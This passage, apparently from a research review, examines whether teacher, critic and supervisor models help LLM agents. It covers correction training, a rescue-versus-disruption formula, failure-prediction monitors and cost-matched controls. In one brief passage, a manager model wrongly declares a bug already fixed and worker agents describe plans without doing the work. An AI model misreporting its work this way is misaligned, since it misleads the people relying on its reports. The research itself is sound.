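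With ESI, the teacher still supervises every attempt. The baseline was the same pair before the changes, so the results don't show whether corrections beat plain imitation. The test layouts also came from the collection used for training. On a task outside that collection, ESI succeeded in four of five cases and an untrained pair in two, but five cases are too few to tell much.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

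The table compares students with their teachers doing the same tasks. The WebShop figures are average scores, and SCoRe's are averages over several tests.

| Method and student | Benchmark | Plain imitation | Trained on corrections | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Llama-3-8B | ALFWorld | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| LEAP, Llama-3-8B | WebShop | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| LEAP, Llama-3.1-8B | InterCode Bash | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
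| LEAP, Llama-3.1-70B | InterCode Bash | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |
| SCoRe, Qwen2.5-7B | Math and factual questions | 42.5 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| SCoRe, Qwen3-8B | Web research | 22.8 | 30.5 | 27.3 |

So a student can surpass its teacher, as LEAP's did by a large margin on ALFWorld. But GPT-4o scored 65.7% there without the hidden state, including where everything was, that it had when it wrote the corrections. The student had also practiced in ALFWorld and learned where the simulated households tend to keep things, while GPT-4o had to rely on general knowledge. On InterCode Bash, where GPT-4o was already strong, the small student stayed far behind.

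The teacher doesn't have to be a better model if it has better information. When Llama-3-8B corrected itself with access to the hidden state, its ALFWorld score rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%, matching its best result with GPT-4o as the teacher. But a stronger teacher can still matter. He et al. found that Qwen3-8B scored 10.2 points lower on ALFWorld when it taught itself than when a much larger model taught it, though the gap was within 5 points on web shopping and search questions.

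SCoRe's teacher had no hidden state. Its Qwen3-8B student outperformed it on web research, but only after the reinforcement learning stage, and the student is from a newer generation of models than the teacher. The student also learned something more general than the specific corrections it was trained on. On 200 math problems that it had failed even with the teacher's corrections, it solved 17.3% after training on other corrected runs and 24.3% after reinforcement learning.

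### When the corrections are wrong

A wrong correction made at run time can spoil that run, but one in the training data can affect every later run. SCoRe guards against this by keeping only runs that end in success. This is a weak check because a student may succeed despite a bad correction, or might have succeeded on a retry anyway, as some agents did in ReplayRCA.

Training on runs that pass every test can still give a student bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues found successful runs in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files more than 20 times in a row. For the larger student, these made up 45 runs, under 4% of the total, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%, almost the level of plain imitation. The smaller student's score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training.

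Failed runs may be worth keeping. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports no clear change in accuracy on HotPotQA or ALFWorld when the training data excluded runs that the teacher failed to complete. The teacher may have made good moves before failing. Even when a long takeover succeeds, its last steps can be less useful. When the teacher took over only failed runs and succeeded, keeping only its first three steps raised accuracy on HotPotQA by 0.34 points.

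In PivotOPD, putting a correction in the wrong place lowered the student's success rate more than making it vague. When He and colleagues replaced the recommended actions with a general instruction to reflect, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate fell from 73.7% to 71.9%. When they gave the hints at random turns instead, it fell to 62.6%. The teacher named a turn within one step of a true mistake in 77.8% of failed ALFWorld runs, and training on its choices worked well despite the errors.

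## Runs rescued and runs spoiled by intervention

A teacher that reviews every run may intervene in one that would have succeeded anyway, which can spoil the result but can't improve it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev et al., 2026) works out when intervention rescues enough failing runs to outweigh the successful ones it spoils. In the paper's tests, a critic that predicted failures very accurately still made most of the agents perform worse.

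### Counting both kinds of change

In one of their tests, Qwen-3-8B answered 100 HotPotQA questions alone and then again with the critic.

| | Succeeds with critic | Fails with critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Fails alone | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the recovery rate and $d$ the disruption rate. Here $p = 0.42$, $r = 7/42 \approx 0.17$ and $d = 11/58 \approx 0.19$. The critic adds $pr$ to the success rate and takes away $(1-p)d$, so the change is

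$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d = 0.07 - 0.11 = -0.04.$$

For the critic to help, $pr$ must be larger than $(1-p)d$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In this test the threshold is 0.53. Qwen failed on only 42% of the questions, so there were too few failures to rescue.

The formula comes from counting alone, so it holds for any change to an agent, including no change. If an agent does the same tasks twice, some results flip by chance, and on average as many flip one way as the other. Then $pr = (1-p)d$, and the threshold equals $p$. In Qwen's case, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

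### An accurate critic with bad results

The critic was a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that estimated the risk of failure as the agent worked. When the risk passed a threshold, normally 0.6, the system either rolled back the latest action or kept it and added a warning. The standard warning told the agent that its action "may lead to task failure" and asked it to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, trying each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, which they had rescaled to match how often runs really failed.

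The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, all running in smolagents. All three attempted 100 HotPotQA questions and 30 GAIA tasks, and Qwen and GLM also attempted 202 ALFWorld tasks. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times.

The critic's accuracy figure is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and this critic scored 0.94. An AUROC describes only the ranking, so it doesn't measure how many good runs a critic will interrupt at a given threshold.

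The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. GLM's ALFWorld figures cover only the two rollback versions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
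| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 |

No version raised any agent's score on HotPotQA or GAIA. The paper highlights MiniMax's 26-point fall on HotPotQA, but its tables contain worse results, including a fall of 34.5 points on GAIA. With 30 GAIA tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so the losses for Qwen and GLM on GAIA may be due to chance, but MiniMax's loss is too large to be.

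### Where the harm came from

The critic's accuracy made little difference to Qwen's score. In a separate comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51.0% with the critic and 49.0% when the same number of interventions came at random moments. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.7 brought the score to 54%, still below the 57% Qwen scored without intervention. A larger critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failures.

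In every loss that Vasudev and colleagues analyzed, the agent alone had the right answer at its first or second step. On HotPotQA, the agents often answered from memory before searching. For a question about which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, so the agent ran a search, and the critic then objected to the search. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

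They recommend that a critic stay silent for the first two steps, but the evidence for early harm is less clear than they suggest. When the critic could intervene only after step 5, Qwen scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, still 4 points below its score alone. If all the harm came from the first two steps, the score should have recovered completely, although 4 points is within the noise. On ALFWorld, the same restriction removed the critic's benefit. Qwen scored 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings, no better than alone.

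MiniMax's accuracy collapsed mostly because the critic's interventions stopped it from finishing. It failed to submit an answer to 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions when it worked alone, and to 46.1% with interventions. With interventions, it answered about 54% of the questions and got 38% of all questions right, so about 70% of its submitted answers were correct, compared with 66% when it worked alone. The questions it managed to answer may have been easier, but the critic doesn't seem to have made its answers worse. A limit on interventions, or a rule that forces an answer before the steps run out, might have prevented much of the loss.

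Fewer interruptions didn't clearly help GLM. Calibration cut its average from 2.50 interventions per task to 0.73, but its score with rollbacks went from 70.3% to 68.7%. GLM seems to have been better than MiniMax at carrying on after an unnecessary interruption.

Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the standard warning with feedback that the agent's own model wrote from the task, the run so far and the action in question. Compared with that warning, the feedback raised Qwen's HotPotQA score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The feedback template included the predicted chance of failure and an instruction to "try a different approach", but it didn't require a diagnosis of the mistake. An agent that already had the right answer was therefore told to abandon it without being given a specific reason.

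### The most a perfect critic could gain

If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the disruption term would disappear and the gain would be $pr$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit by counting interventions only in runs that had failed without them. For comparison, they ran the agent twice on each task and took the better result.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfect failure prediction | Better of two runs |
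|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

The second run solved 26% of the questions that Qwen had failed, 23% of GLM's and 31% of MiniMax's. The critic's rollbacks rescued 18%, 16% and 11%. So even with perfect timing, the critic was worth less to a failing agent than a fresh start. (The paper's text gives the better of two runs a gain of 11 to 17 points, but its table shows 6.7 to 11.)

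Reaching either ceiling requires the answer key, and a second full run takes more compute than a warning. Choosing between two finished runs is also difficult. When only one of the two was right, the critic's scores picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, which is no better overall than guessing.

Web research agents' own confidence becomes informative once they finish a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step. This predicted failure with an average AUROC of only 0.60 halfway through a run, but 0.85 at the end. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence referred to one they later abandoned.

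Li and colleagues then compared two uses of that confidence. In the first, the agent stopped to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the second, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again after being told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models and on all three benchmarks. Restarting may not suit every task, because an agent that edits files leaves changes to clean up, unlike one that searches the web. Confidence halfway through a run was also more useful on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

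### A pilot before deployment

Since $r$ and $d$ depend on the agent, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them before deployment. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimates the three rates, and deploys the critic only if $p$ is comfortably above the threshold.

The ALFWorld pilot gave $r \approx 0.12$, $d \approx 0.56$ and $p \approx 0.89$. Because $p$ exceeds the threshold of $0.56/0.68 \approx 0.82$, the rule recommends intervention. These rounded rates are consistent with 150 runs (three attempts at each of 50 tasks) in which the critic rescued 16 of 134 failures and spoiled 9 of 16 successes. The predicted gain would then be $(16-9)/150$, or about 4.7 percentage points.

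A disruption rate based on 16 successful runs is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.77, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87. If the critic had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time.

The full test also showed gains, but not of the size seen in the pilot. The pilot's procedure, rollbacks with calibrated scores, gained 1.1 points with Qwen and 0.3 with GLM. The best result, a 2.8-point gain with Qwen, came from warnings with raw scores. Its p-value was 0.014, but it was the best of at least four versions, and a standard correction for four comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.056.

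A small pilot is therefore better at detecting large losses than at confirming small gains. With 50 tasks, MiniMax's 26-point fall on HotPotQA would be a net loss of 13 tasks, which is easy to notice. But if an average of five results flip each way by chance, the change in the score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is larger than any gain in the full experiment.

The rates also don't carry over well from one benchmark to another. Vasudev and colleagues pooled HotPotQA and GAIA and got $r = 0.25$ and $d = 0.15$ for GLM, which gives a threshold of 0.38. GLM failed 66% of the time on GAIA, so these rates predict a gain of 11 points, but all four versions lowered its score. Qwen's pooled rates also wrongly predict a gain on GAIA. The small number of GAIA tasks may explain this, but the pooled counts are also inconsistent with other figures in the paper. For MiniMax, the counts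 are 61 rescued and 62 spoiled runs, which can't produce a fall of 26 points, and the ratio given in the text is 7.3 spoiled runs for every rescued one.

Even a high failure rate doesn't guarantee that intervention will help. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen write patches for SWE-bench Lite in a single step, without tools. It failed 90% of the time, but warnings left its score unchanged and rollbacks lowered it by 2.2 points. If the agent can't use the intervention to recover, $r$ is close to zero and the threshold approaches 1.

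In an undated blog post, Snorkel AI reports a similar contrast from repeated rounds of criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.1% to 56.9% on easy tasks and rose from 0% to 60% on hard ones. Only eight tasks got worse and only three got better. The hard tasks were also chosen because the model had failed them, so its score on them could hardly do anything but rise.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

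The critic did little better than random timing, possibly because it recognized difficult tasks more than failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two Django bugs. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. Suppose a scorer gives every attempt at the first bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9, without reading any of them. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but only 0.50 within each bug, because it can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same bug.

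They split the usual AUROC into two parts,

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ compares runs of one agent on one task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs of the first kind. In their data $w$ was below 0.07%, so a monitor could earn a high pooled score with no idea of how the current run was going. A scorer that knew only each task's failure rate reached 0.945, about the same as Vasudev and colleagues' critic.

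Early in a run, the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested reached a within-task AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55. They did better later in the run and with weaker agents. Among 17 agents, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Failing runs may therefore be hardest for a teacher to detect in the agents that people most want to use.

This comparison didn't include the critic from *The Intervention Paradox*, so the critic's 0.94 may contain more information about individual runs than the comparison suggests. The same doubt applies to the confidence scores of web research agents, which are also pooled across many tasks.

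Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful for deciding which to attempt and how much compute to give them, but it is much less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run. In simulations with recorded coding runs, stopping unpromising ones early became worthwhile only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached 0.84 to 0.93. Those figures apply to a monitor that abandons runs to save tokens. More false alarms could be acceptable from a teacher that gives harmless advice.

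### Two continuations from the same state

The closest independent test of the trade-off, in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also used ALFWorld, but with a much more capable agent. Qwen3-14B solved about 70% of the tasks, compared with 6% to 15% for the agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. The researchers sometimes replaced what the agent saw with an out-of-date observation, then continued the run from the same state twice, once normally and once with a "refresh", an extra command to look around. The model always chose its most likely next word, so chance differences between the two continuations shouldn't affect the counts.

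With accurate observations, the agent alone solved 93 of 106 tasks. The refresh rescued 2 of the 13 failures and spoiled 6 of the 93 successes, a net loss of four tasks. The agent's failure rate was 0.12, below the 0.30 at which the refresh would break even. With observations two steps out of date, the refresh rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10. It therefore hurt the agent when observations were accurate and probably helped when they were out of date, although the improvement could be chance.

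In another test, the agent was told to replan without looking around, an instruction very close to a generic warning. With accurate observations, this lowered success by 14.9 points, more than the refresh did. With outdated observations, it raised success by 1.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the refresh. Looking around helped even when the system hid the new observation from the agent, so new information doesn't explain the whole effect.

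To avoid the harmful cases, Xiao and colleagues trained a small program called CIR to apply the same accounting to each state of a run. It estimates $p_0$, the chance of success if the agent continues, and $p_1$, the chance after a refresh. It then calculates

$$u = (1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1).$$

The first term is large when the run would probably fail without a refresh and succeed with one, and the second is large when the run would probably succeed without a refresh and fail with one. With $\lambda = 1$ the score is $p_1 - p_0$, but CIR uses $\lambda = 2$, which counts harm double. It intervenes at most once per run, and only if $u$ is high enough and the run looks likely both to contain a bad observation and to fail.

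On 75 new tasks, each tested under four conditions, CIR rescued 11 runs and spoiled 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never interrupted a run with accurate observations. A simpler program that looked only for suspicious observations, and stepped in about as often, rescued 6 runs and spoiled none. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance. The errors were artificial and all of one kind, which probably makes them easier to recognize than an agent's own mistakes.

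### Why specific advice can do better

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a failing run recoverable. They ran nearly 900,000 trajectories with four models and nine benchmarks, changing one part of the agent at a time. One change returned error messages to the agent and let it retry. When Qwen3.5-9B failed on HotPotQA questions that it had to research, this change rescued 24.2% of the runs with a visible error, such as an invalid action, but only 1.5% of those without one. On SQuAD, a reading test, it rescued 76.9% and 1.3% respectively, though almost all of those rescues were corrections to the answer's format.

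Giving the agent error messages never lowered a score by five points or more across 96 comparisons. These messages appear only when something has gone wrong, so they don't interrupt runs without errors. Asking the agent to revise its finished work without telling it whether the work was right doubled the number of tokens and raised the score by at least five points in only 7 of the 96 comparisons.

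Seeing an error isn't always enough for a model to fix it, either. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen3.5-9B received an error in at least 70% of runs but repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results didn't point to a fix. A teacher could help here by diagnosing the failure.

The table applies the same formula to several interventions. The Agent KB row is for the version that retried every task. The LivePlan row uses the 28 runs it rescued and the 7 it spoiled with MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

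| Intervention | $p$ | $r$ | $d$ | Threshold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.53 | −4.0 |
| Critic, ALFWorld pilot | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.82 | +4.7 |
| Refresh, accurate observations | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 | −3.8 |
| CIR, observations two steps old | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | +9.3 |
| Agent KB, GPT-4.1 on GAIA | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 | +6.1 |
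| LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +4.2 |

The formula necessarily accounts for both the failures and the gains. The recovery rates in the table differ by a factor of about three, while the disruption rates vary much more, from 0.02 to 0.56. LivePlan's agent failed only a quarter of its tasks, so by the standards of the ALFWorld pilot it should have been left alone, but it gained because the intervention spoiled few of its successes. Vasudev and colleagues' conclusion that intervention suits agents that usually fail therefore depends on their critic's high disruption rate.

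Specific advice can spoil fewer runs because it gives the agent something to check. If the teacher wrongly flags a file, the agent can open it, find nothing wrong and carry on. An agent given a generic warning can only ignore it or change course, and changing course is a mistake if its answer was already right. LivePlan's results fit this, since its ready-made messages spoiled more runs than advice written for the problem. In the paired test of Sentry by Ji and colleagues, messages with a diagnosis and evidence also produced far more recoveries than they prevented.

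Specific advice still has to be correct, unlike SAGE's plan to edit a nonexistent file. The systems that report gains also differ from the setup in *The Intervention Paradox* because most use a far larger model as the teacher, and many work on long coding tasks, where an agent can't finish at the first step. A direct test would give MiniMax-M2.1 a strong teacher on the same HotPotQA questions, with the same trigger, and vary only the advice.

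A developer can't assume that help designed for one agent is safe for another without testing it. Jin and colleagues gave instructions optimized for Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Sol's score on HotPotQA questions with the evidence supplied fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. The correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, almost as often as before, but the instructions had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet. Returning error messages and allowing a retry didn't fix the problem, but even a small pilot with the new model would have revealed it.

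## Whether the gain survives a fair comparison

A pilot like the one Vasudev and colleagues recommend can show that an agent does better with a teacher, but not that the advice caused the improvement, because adding a teacher usually changes other things too. For example, the agent may get another attempt or more steps, and either could raise the score without any advice.

| What else could explain the gain | Control |
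|---|---|
| An extra attempt | Give the agent alone the same number of attempts |
| More computation | Let the agent alone spend as much, on longer or repeated runs |
| A stronger model in the system | Have the stronger model do the task alone |
| Knowledge of which runs failed | Hide the outcomes from the teacher and from any rule that decides on a retry |
| Chance | Run the same tasks repeatedly with and without the teacher, and count changes in both directions |
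| The mere interruption | Interrupt the agent at the same moments with a message that contains no useful advice |

Agent KB's largest gain, for instance, fails the first control because it compares three attempts with one.

### A 6-point gain at equal spending

In an invented example, an agent solves 60 of 100 programming tasks at \$1 per task. With a teacher, it solves 66 at \$1.30 per task.

The developer could spend the extra \$30 on reruns instead. Suppose that 30 of the 40 failed runs leave one of the project's own tests failing, so the developer can identify them without an answer key. Rerunning those 30 tasks costs \$30, and if one rerun in five succeeds, the agent solves 6 more tasks.

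| | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60 | \$100 |
| Agent with teacher | 66 | \$130 |
| Agent alone, with 30 reruns | 66 | \$130 |

The teacher's 6-point gain disappears when spending is equal. If the teacher had added only \$10, the same money would have bought ten reruns and about two solved tasks, so four of the six points would have remained. The reruns also depend on the visible tests. Without those tests, the developer would have to rerun tasks blindly and choose between two answers, and the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* made that choice no better than guessing.

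The 6 points could also be due to chance. If the teacher rescued 14 runs and spoiled 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

### More computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several models, or copies of one model, read each other's messages. Five compared such systems both with a single run and with several independent answers, usually combined by majority vote. The multi-agent system beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the independent answers. In most of those 53, its lead over the single run was small enough to be due to chance.

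In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate scored 74.7%, so the discussion had made the answers worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rules out a gain when an alternative does at least as well as the system being tested without using more resources, and considers a gain established only when the alternative does worse despite using at least as many.

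The audit is weaker evidence against teachers than against debates. Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems, so they aren't a fair sample of the literature. Voting also works best when answers are short. Two agents that fix the same bug rarely write identical code, so a reviewer has to judge which version is right.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens. The questions required several facts, and the models had no tools. With 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0%, a debate 38.0% and a chain of workers 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the single model scored 29.0%, well below the debate's 37.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason on that budget.

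They also give a theoretical argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single model can read, and $M$ a message written from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from.

A teacher's advice doesn't replace the agent's record, so the agent loses no information by receiving it. By the same argument, advice based only on that record wouldn't help an agent that already used the record perfectly. Real agents don't use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when a single model uses a long or noisy context badly, and agents' trajectories are often both long and noisy. The argument also doesn't apply to a teacher that brings in test results, hidden facts or knowledge that only a stronger model has.

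### When a coordinator helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six benchmarks. In their centralized design, a coordinator divides the task among several workers, checks their results and combines them. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With a coordinator | Relative change |
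|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 50.6 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 27.8 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

The coordinator helped when the work split naturally into separate parts. In a financial analysis, one worker could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could study its operations. But in PlanCraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The coordinator assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every worker could already see.

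Much of the finance gain didn't require supervision. When the workers never communicated and a program just joined their outputs, the score still rose by 57%, or about 20 of the 28 points gained. Checking and coordination can account for only the remaining 8 or so.

Kim and colleagues describe the systems as matched for computation, but the coordinated systems must have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. Their average success rate was nearly the same, 46.3% against 46.6%, but they had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The experiment probably equalized the limit on steps rather than tokens, so the finance result might shrink if the single agent could use as many tokens.

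They also conclude that coordination stops helping once the agent alone succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule matched the results for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, each combination used only 20 tasks, and the corresponding effect in their statistical model is no longer significant when they account for having only six benchmarks. The coordinator also lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench, even though the agent alone scored well below 45% there.

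### Whether the stronger model should do the work

The advisor tool saved money, but the advisor model scored higher when it did the task itself. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the pair cost more and scored lower than a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each worked alone on 116 programming contest problems, then reviewed each other's programs and their own. The reviewer couldn't run code or see the tests, and it submitted the final program itself.

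| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Rescued / spoiled | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 (71.6%) | | \$0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 / 6 | \$0.312 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 104 (89.7%) | 26 / 5 | \$0.443 |
| Opus 4.7 | none | 106 (91.4%) | | \$0.226 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 / 3 | \$0.389 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 / 13 | \$0.382 |

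GPT-5.5 solved 21 more tasks with Opus reviewing its work than it did alone. But Opus alone solved two more than the pair, at about half the cost. GPT-5.5 also gained 15 tasks by reviewing its own work, so most of the improvement didn't require a stronger model. Some of it may not have required a review either, but none of the six conditions tested this by giving GPT-5.5 a second independent attempt.

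In the last row, the weaker model replaced 13 correct programs with incorrect ones. The model that wrote the programs could not reject these changes, whereas an agent that receives advice could.

### A manager and a worker

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, March 2026) tested a more active teacher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed GPT-5-mini, a much cheaper model that worked on bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The manager could only read and write text, while the worker had full access to the code.

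1. The manager reads the bug report and writes two or three questions about the code.
2. Workers look for the answers and report back. The manager can ask further questions, for up to three rounds.
3. The manager writes a plan with specific changes.
4. A worker carries out the plan and may adapt it to what it finds.
5. The manager approves the result or sends exact corrections, which the worker must follow. There are at most three rounds of implementation.

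Liu compared this pipeline with four alternatives. The token counts are estimates per task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Sonnet tokens | GPT-5-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet manages GPT-5-mini | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | none |
| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | none | 15,000 |
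| GPT-5-mini manages GPT-5-mini | 21 of 50 (42%) | none | 75,000 |

The managed pair did about as well as Sonnet alone. They differed by four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The pair used far fewer Sonnet tokens but more than twice as many tokens in total. If all tokens of a given model cost the same, the pair is cheaper as long as a GPT-5-mini token costs less than about 39% as much as a Sonnet token.

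The last configuration, in which GPT-5-mini manages itself, is a control because it keeps the pipeline but removes the stronger model. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 22 alone, 21 with itself as manager and 32 with Sonnet as manager. The extra steps and messages therefore don't explain the gain. But the worker used about four times as many tokens with a manager as it did alone, and no configuration used those tokens for four independent attempts instead.

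Reviewing finished work added only five solved tasks, which could also be chance. Liu concludes that a manager helps more by directing the work than by checking it. The comparison is slightly inconsistent because the review-only prompts changed between batches of tasks.

Liu attributes the results to how developers train models. A model learns to read files, edit code, run commands and draw conclusions in one continuous session, and gets little practice at delegating work or following someone else's narrow instructions. When the manager could open files, it tended to read one and wrongly declare the bug already fixed. Workers given a broad question often described what they planned to do instead of doing it. The pipeline works around these problems by having the manager write text and the worker use tools, while ordinary code decides when to move to the next phase.

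Liu recommends training models to delegate, to work within a fixed scope, and to recognize when to explore freely and when to follow instructions exactly. A lack of such training is a plausible diagnosis, but the study didn't train a model to test it. The evidence on file access comes from five tasks, of which managers with access solved none or one and managers without it solved two or three. Two identical runs on another ten tasks solved five and four, so the difference on five tasks means very little. Newer models may also have had more practice at delegation.

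### The same score for fewer tokens

A teacher can also save more tokens than it uses, even if the agents don't solve more tasks. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SupervisorAgent, which watches a team of agents. Simple rules trigger it after an error, during repetitive behavior, or when a tool returns a very long text. It can then give advice, replace the tool's output with a corrected or shorter version, start a separate check, or let the agents continue.

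On the 165 public GAIA tasks, GPT-4.1 agents in smolagents solved 84 with the supervisor and 84 without it. The supervisor reduced average use from about 528,000 tokens per task to 371,000, or by 29.68%, including its own tokens. It also made each task take up to a minute and a half longer.

Supervised and unsupervised agents were about equally accurate when given the same number of attempts. With two attempts, the supervised agents solved 97 tasks and the unsupervised ones solved 96. With three, they solved 104 and 102, respectively.

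Most of the saving didn't come from correcting mistakes. The saving fell to 15.96% when Lin and colleagues turned off the shortening of long texts. The agents solved 79 tasks without error correction and 80 without advice on inefficient behavior, but differences that small could be chance. Shortening can also remove page structure or signs that a text continued, which agents sometimes relied on, and scores dropped by about 1.3 points on two of the five other benchmarks.

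The baseline was also unusually wasteful with tokens. AWorld, another agent framework, solved 60% of the GAIA tasks with about 128,000 tokens each, roughly a third of what the supervised team used. AWorld relies more on external tools, so the comparison isn't like for like, but a developer who wants to save tokens might do better to change the framework than to add a supervisor. Lin and colleagues tested AWorld with their supervisor only on the 30 most token-intensive GAIA tasks. It solved 11 of them, compared with 7 for AWorld alone, but used about 224,000 tokens instead of 155,000.

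### Known outcomes

A teacher that knows the result has an advantage it won't have in practice. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tests Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers, shows how much an experiment has to withhold from the teacher. The reviewers could read and run the code, but they couldn't see the scoring tests, the official fix or the original agent's messages. They also had no internet access, because the fix was public. These restrictions don't remove what a model remembers from training.

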